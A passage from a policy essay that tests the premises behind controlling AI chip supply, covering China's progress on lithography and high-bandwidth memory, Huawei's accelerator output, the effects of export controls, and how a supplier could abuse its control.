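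The most important difference between chips and uranium is that a model trained on chips can be copied. A state needs more uranium to build a second bomb, but a developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost and use the same chips to train another. A thief who takes the weights from a licensed data centre gets the result of the whole training run without owning any of the chips used for it.

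Someone who steals a model still needs chips to run it. Each copy of a model the size of Kimi-K3 would need 20 H200s, so 20,000 chips would run 1,000 copies. How much limiting the supply of chips helps depends on the danger. One copy might be enough to help somebody design a pathogen, but a state that wants to automate its weapons research would need thousands.

The uranium comparison, even if only partly right, supports controls on fabs, lithography machines and large clusters. It gives little support for trying to keep small numbers of chips from everyone who might misuse them. Any control on chips would also need equally good protection for model weights. AI Frontiers prefers bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for a technology that many countries have. Such bodies can make AI safer where governments cooperate, but they don't restrict who can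 have it.

### Premise 3: states that lose access cannot soon replace the supply

Nearly every country would fail to build a leading chip industry within a decade, so whether control of chip supply limits who can build advanced AI depends mainly on China. China's two main obstacles are lithography and memory, according to CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026).

*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun producing its own immersion DUV lithography machines. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT will get the first machines this year, and that ASML's shares fell by more than 7% on the news. Its title is a mocking reference to a forecast from a month earlier that was about something else.

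That forecast, AI Futures Project and The Substrate's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, estimates when Chinese machines will make 7-nanometre chips commercially and on a large scale. One of its methods starts from how long the rest of the industry took. The first DUV research tool appeared in 1988 and TSMC reached commercial 7-nanometre production in 2018, 30 years later. The lithography company SMEE started work in China in 2002, which gives

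2002 + 30 = 2032.

Counting instead from each company's first commercial tool, 1991 for ASML and 2011 for SMEE, gives 2038. The other method treats China's best prototype in 2025 as equivalent to ASML's machines in 2007. ASML needed another eight to 11 years from that point, and adding those years to 2025 gives a date between 2033 and 2036.

The new machines are an early step on this path. The forecast mentions a Chinese company that hoped to mass-produce 28-nanometre machines in 2027, so the news from July suggests that China is perhaps a year ahead of that plan. But the 25 or so machines planned by the end of 2027 are far fewer than the roughly 180 DUV machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024. The Standard's *Inclusive governance takes center stage* (2026) describes the programme as a way to protect China's supply of older chips.

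| Source of the estimate | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project and The Substrate, from the industry's history | 2032–2038 for large-scale 7-nanometre production | 2038–2044 for large-scale 5-nanometre production |
| AI Futures Project and The Substrate, from ASML's products | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |

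Patel's dates and the forecast's may be compatible, because ASML had arguably pre-commercial EUV machines for 13 years before chipmakers used them in production. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) describes a similar gap between a prototype and a product. The Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex has shown an EUV light source and says that 90% of its components are Chinese. The company promises a commercial version in three to five years, but the light source performs far below what a fab needs, and experts doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years.

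One company's history is weak evidence for any forecast, and China could move faster than ASML did. It knows which approaches failed, it has hired former ASML engineers, and it can use AI for some of the research. The current phase of its national chip fund has $48 billion to invest. But its suppliers of lenses, lasers and chemicals have much less experience, and Chinese companies make under 1% of the light-sensitive coatings that even older DUV machines need.

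Without EUV, Chinese fabs also fit fewer transistors on each wafer. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold advantage through 2030.

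High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled over 10 million foreign stacks before the United States banned sales in December 2024, and that stockpile should run out this year. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) finds that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT has sent samples of the HBM3E generation to Chinese chip designers, but only 20–30% of its output works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At a 25% yield, CXMT would need nearly three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same amount of usable memory.

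Huawei's accelerators combine these weaknesses. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

1,000 × 8 = 8,000,

or half that of an H100. Tom's Hardware instead rates one version, the 950PR, between the H100 and the H200. Precision may explain some of the disagreement. The Ascend can work on 4-bit numbers, at about 2,000 trillion operations a second, and the H100 has no 4-bit mode of its own. A customer whose model runs well at 4 bits would find the two chips closer than their TPP suggests.

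Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Half of them have slower memory than HBM, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates in H100-equivalents.

| Year and assumption | Huawei's output | Nvidia's output | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | 23 million | Under 4% |
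| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | About 11 million | Nearly 100 million | About 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese memory | 12–18 million | Held at the 2028 level | 12–18% |

Epoch AI assumes Huawei will get 65% of CXMT's HBM in 2028, so other Chinese chip designers might add about half as much compute as Huawei does. The estimates would also be too low if Huawei had an unidentified source of memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's 950PR chip doesn't use HBM, but Tom's Hardware reports that a card built on it carries 112 gigabytes of HBM from a manufacturer Huawei won't name.

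Other figures look much better for China. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), from Chinese state media, cites a TrendForce forecast that China's shipments of high-end AI chips will reach 5 million this year. A post by the forum user gotodistance, in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, cites a Bernstein forecast that Chinese companies will be able to supply $91 billion of AI chips in 2028, slightly more than the country's demand. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table, because a chip count doesn't account for how powerful each chip is, and a country can meet its customers' demand in dollars while having a fraction of another country's compute.

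Semafor goes further and argues that China is overcoming its shortage, citing a 2,850% rise in chipmakers' profits in the first half of 2026. But much of the memory industry's profit comes from a worldwide shortage of ordinary memory, so it is weak evidence about accelerators. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI.

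Matching the United States is not the only thing that matters. On the treaty's assumption of 8-bit arithmetic at half speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If one developer could use all of Huawei's output for 2026, it would reach 10²⁷ operations, the highest limit in the treaty proposals, in

10²⁷ ÷ (880,000 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.1 million seconds,

or 13 days. No developer will get all those chips, and linking them is hard. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei's own engineers could not get a run to finish, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. But a tenth of the chips would still be enough in about four months.

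Premise 3 is therefore strong, probably into the 2030s, if the aim is to keep China from having as much compute as the United States. It is already false if the aim is to keep China below a fixed level of capability, which would need China's agreement. The premise holds for longer for other excluded states, because Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China and exports few chips.

### Premise 4: reliable access weakens the motive to build an independent supply

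Nuclear fuel banks persuaded few countries to give up enrichment, but chips may be different because an independent chip supply costs much more than enrichment. TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto will cost $17 billion, even though the company already knows how to run one. Most governments would never build such a plant, even without a guaranteed supply of chips.

A government that wants prestige may be content with a national model and a large data centre, both of which it can build with foreign chips. One that wants sovereignty will object that the supplier can stop deliveries, and a contract will reassure it only as far as it trusts the supplier. Argentina and Brazil kept small uranium enrichment plants although they could have bought fuel, so a low price alone doesn't remove the desire for sovereignty.

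Chinese companies did less to develop domestic chip-making equipment while they could buy it abroad. The Chinese toolmaker SMEE had a 90-nanometre lithography machine by 2011 but has sold almost none to chipmakers. A Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no manufacturer "has ever dared to activate such a machine". Huawei began to support domestic equipment makers in earnest after it lost access to TSMC in September 2020, and Chinese makers of etching and cleaning tools have sold far more since the export controls. An article in American Affairs argues that China did not always pursue self-reliance in chips aggressively, and that competition with the United States over AI now drives the effort.

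The Chinese government sought self-sufficiency in chip-making equipment long before American pressure stopped the first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019. It backed SMEE's work in 2002 and included EUV machines in its 2015 industrial plan. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* concludes that relaxing export controls would not keep China dependent, because Beijing pursues imports and self-sufficiency together. Chinese officials have reportedly told AI laboratories to run their finished models on Chinese chips while considering whether to allow imports of Nvidia's H200 for advanced research.

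Sales of Nvidia's H200 to China are the closest thing to a test of whether controlling chip supply limits who can build advanced AI. The United States opened the way for these sales in January 2026, after banning a weaker, earlier chip, the H20, in 2025. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, Chinese officials pushed companies towards domestic accelerators while Nvidia waited for permission. Nvidia later reported that H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Eric Xu of Huawei says Chinese chips are less powerful but their supply is assured, so the country should clearly aim for full self-sufficiency.

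Xu has an obvious interest in saying so. He also says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but the research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators and 572,000 from Huawei in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44% in a year, so Huawei may have overtaken it since. The episode suggests that a supplier cannot easily restore trust by reopening sales. Iran likewise still cites the Eurodif dispute to justify enriching its own uranium.

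Export controls have probably sped up China's investment in its own chip-making, though nobody can measure by how much. Whether that makes them a mistake depends on when advanced AI becomes dangerous. If the controls bring Chinese EUV production forward from 2038 to 2035, someone who expects the most dangerous models before 2030 would accept that in return for China having less compute now. But if those models are expected in the 2040s, it would have been better to keep Chinese fabs buying from ASML for as long as possible.

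If the premise holds only for companies, and not for governments that see chips as a security matter, supply guarantees are still worth offering to countries that have never been cut off, but they will do little to slow China. The governments that control the supply would then have limited time to use that control. AI Frontiers similarly argues that the main question about export controls in general is how to use the time they provide.

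### Premise 5: those who control the supply will use it for the purpose they give

The first three premises make this one more important. If chips determine who can build advanced AI, whoever controls them has power over every other country's economy and security, and the stronger that control is, the more harm its misuse causes.

The United States has so far used its control over chip exports for several purposes. Officials have cited security in refusing licences, but they have also obtained investment in the United States from Gulf buyers, put a 25% tariff on chips bound for China, and relaxed the terms for the UAE partly because of its help against Iran. These aims may all be reasonable, but pursuing them together makes it harder for buyers to trust a promise of chips in return for safety.

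The clearest abuse is coercion. A supplier could threaten to stop deliveries to win an unrelated dispute, and the threat would be much stronger if the chips needed a renewable licence to run. Even an unused threat might change how a dependent country votes or whom it trades with. Smaller states would be the most vulnerable because they have nothing comparable to withhold, whereas China can respond by withholding gallium and germanium.

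Commercial advantage is harder to separate from a rule's stated purpose, because the same rule can serve both. The November 2026 rule exempts American cloud companies in Brazil from the licence that their local competitors need. This may prevent diversion, but it also brings the American companies customers. According to Epoch AI's figures, the five largest American owners' share of the world's AI compute was already rising before then. Their own spending could account for all of that rise, but controls that make other companies rent compute instead of buying it would push the share higher.

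The danger of concentrated power goes beyond profit. Belfield's partnership would use priority access to the newest chips to reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one, and whoever ran a large reserve could train a model on the chips withheld from everyone else. Fewer projects would mean less pressure to cut corners on safety, but nobody could compete with the remaining project or replace it if its leaders behaved badly.

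The proposed limits on whoever controls chip supply address different abuses. Granting licences in advance, and letting the supplier revoke them only after an independent body finds a breach, would protect buyers from coercion. Requiring several governments to sign each permit would stop one government from approving its own training runs, provided the others could refuse. Voting caps like Intelsat's would reduce the largest member's power over time. Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China inspect each other's sites, so the leading countries would have to obey the limits they set for everyone else.

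No government has accepted limits like these on its control of chips. Giving more governments a veto would also make it harder to act quickly against a real threat. The strongest check on the United States at present is its dependence on Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers. Those countries also depend on the United States, so this check works better against an extreme demand than against a gradual change in the terms.

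If premise 5 is only partly true, control of chips can still limit who builds advanced AI, but the limit will partly depend on the controller's interests rather than on how dangerous the models are. A safe developer in an unpopular country could lose its supply while a careless one in the controller's own country kept growing. Buyers who expect this will look for other suppliers, even at a higher price, which gives Chinese chipmakers the foreign customers they will want once they can meet domestic demand.
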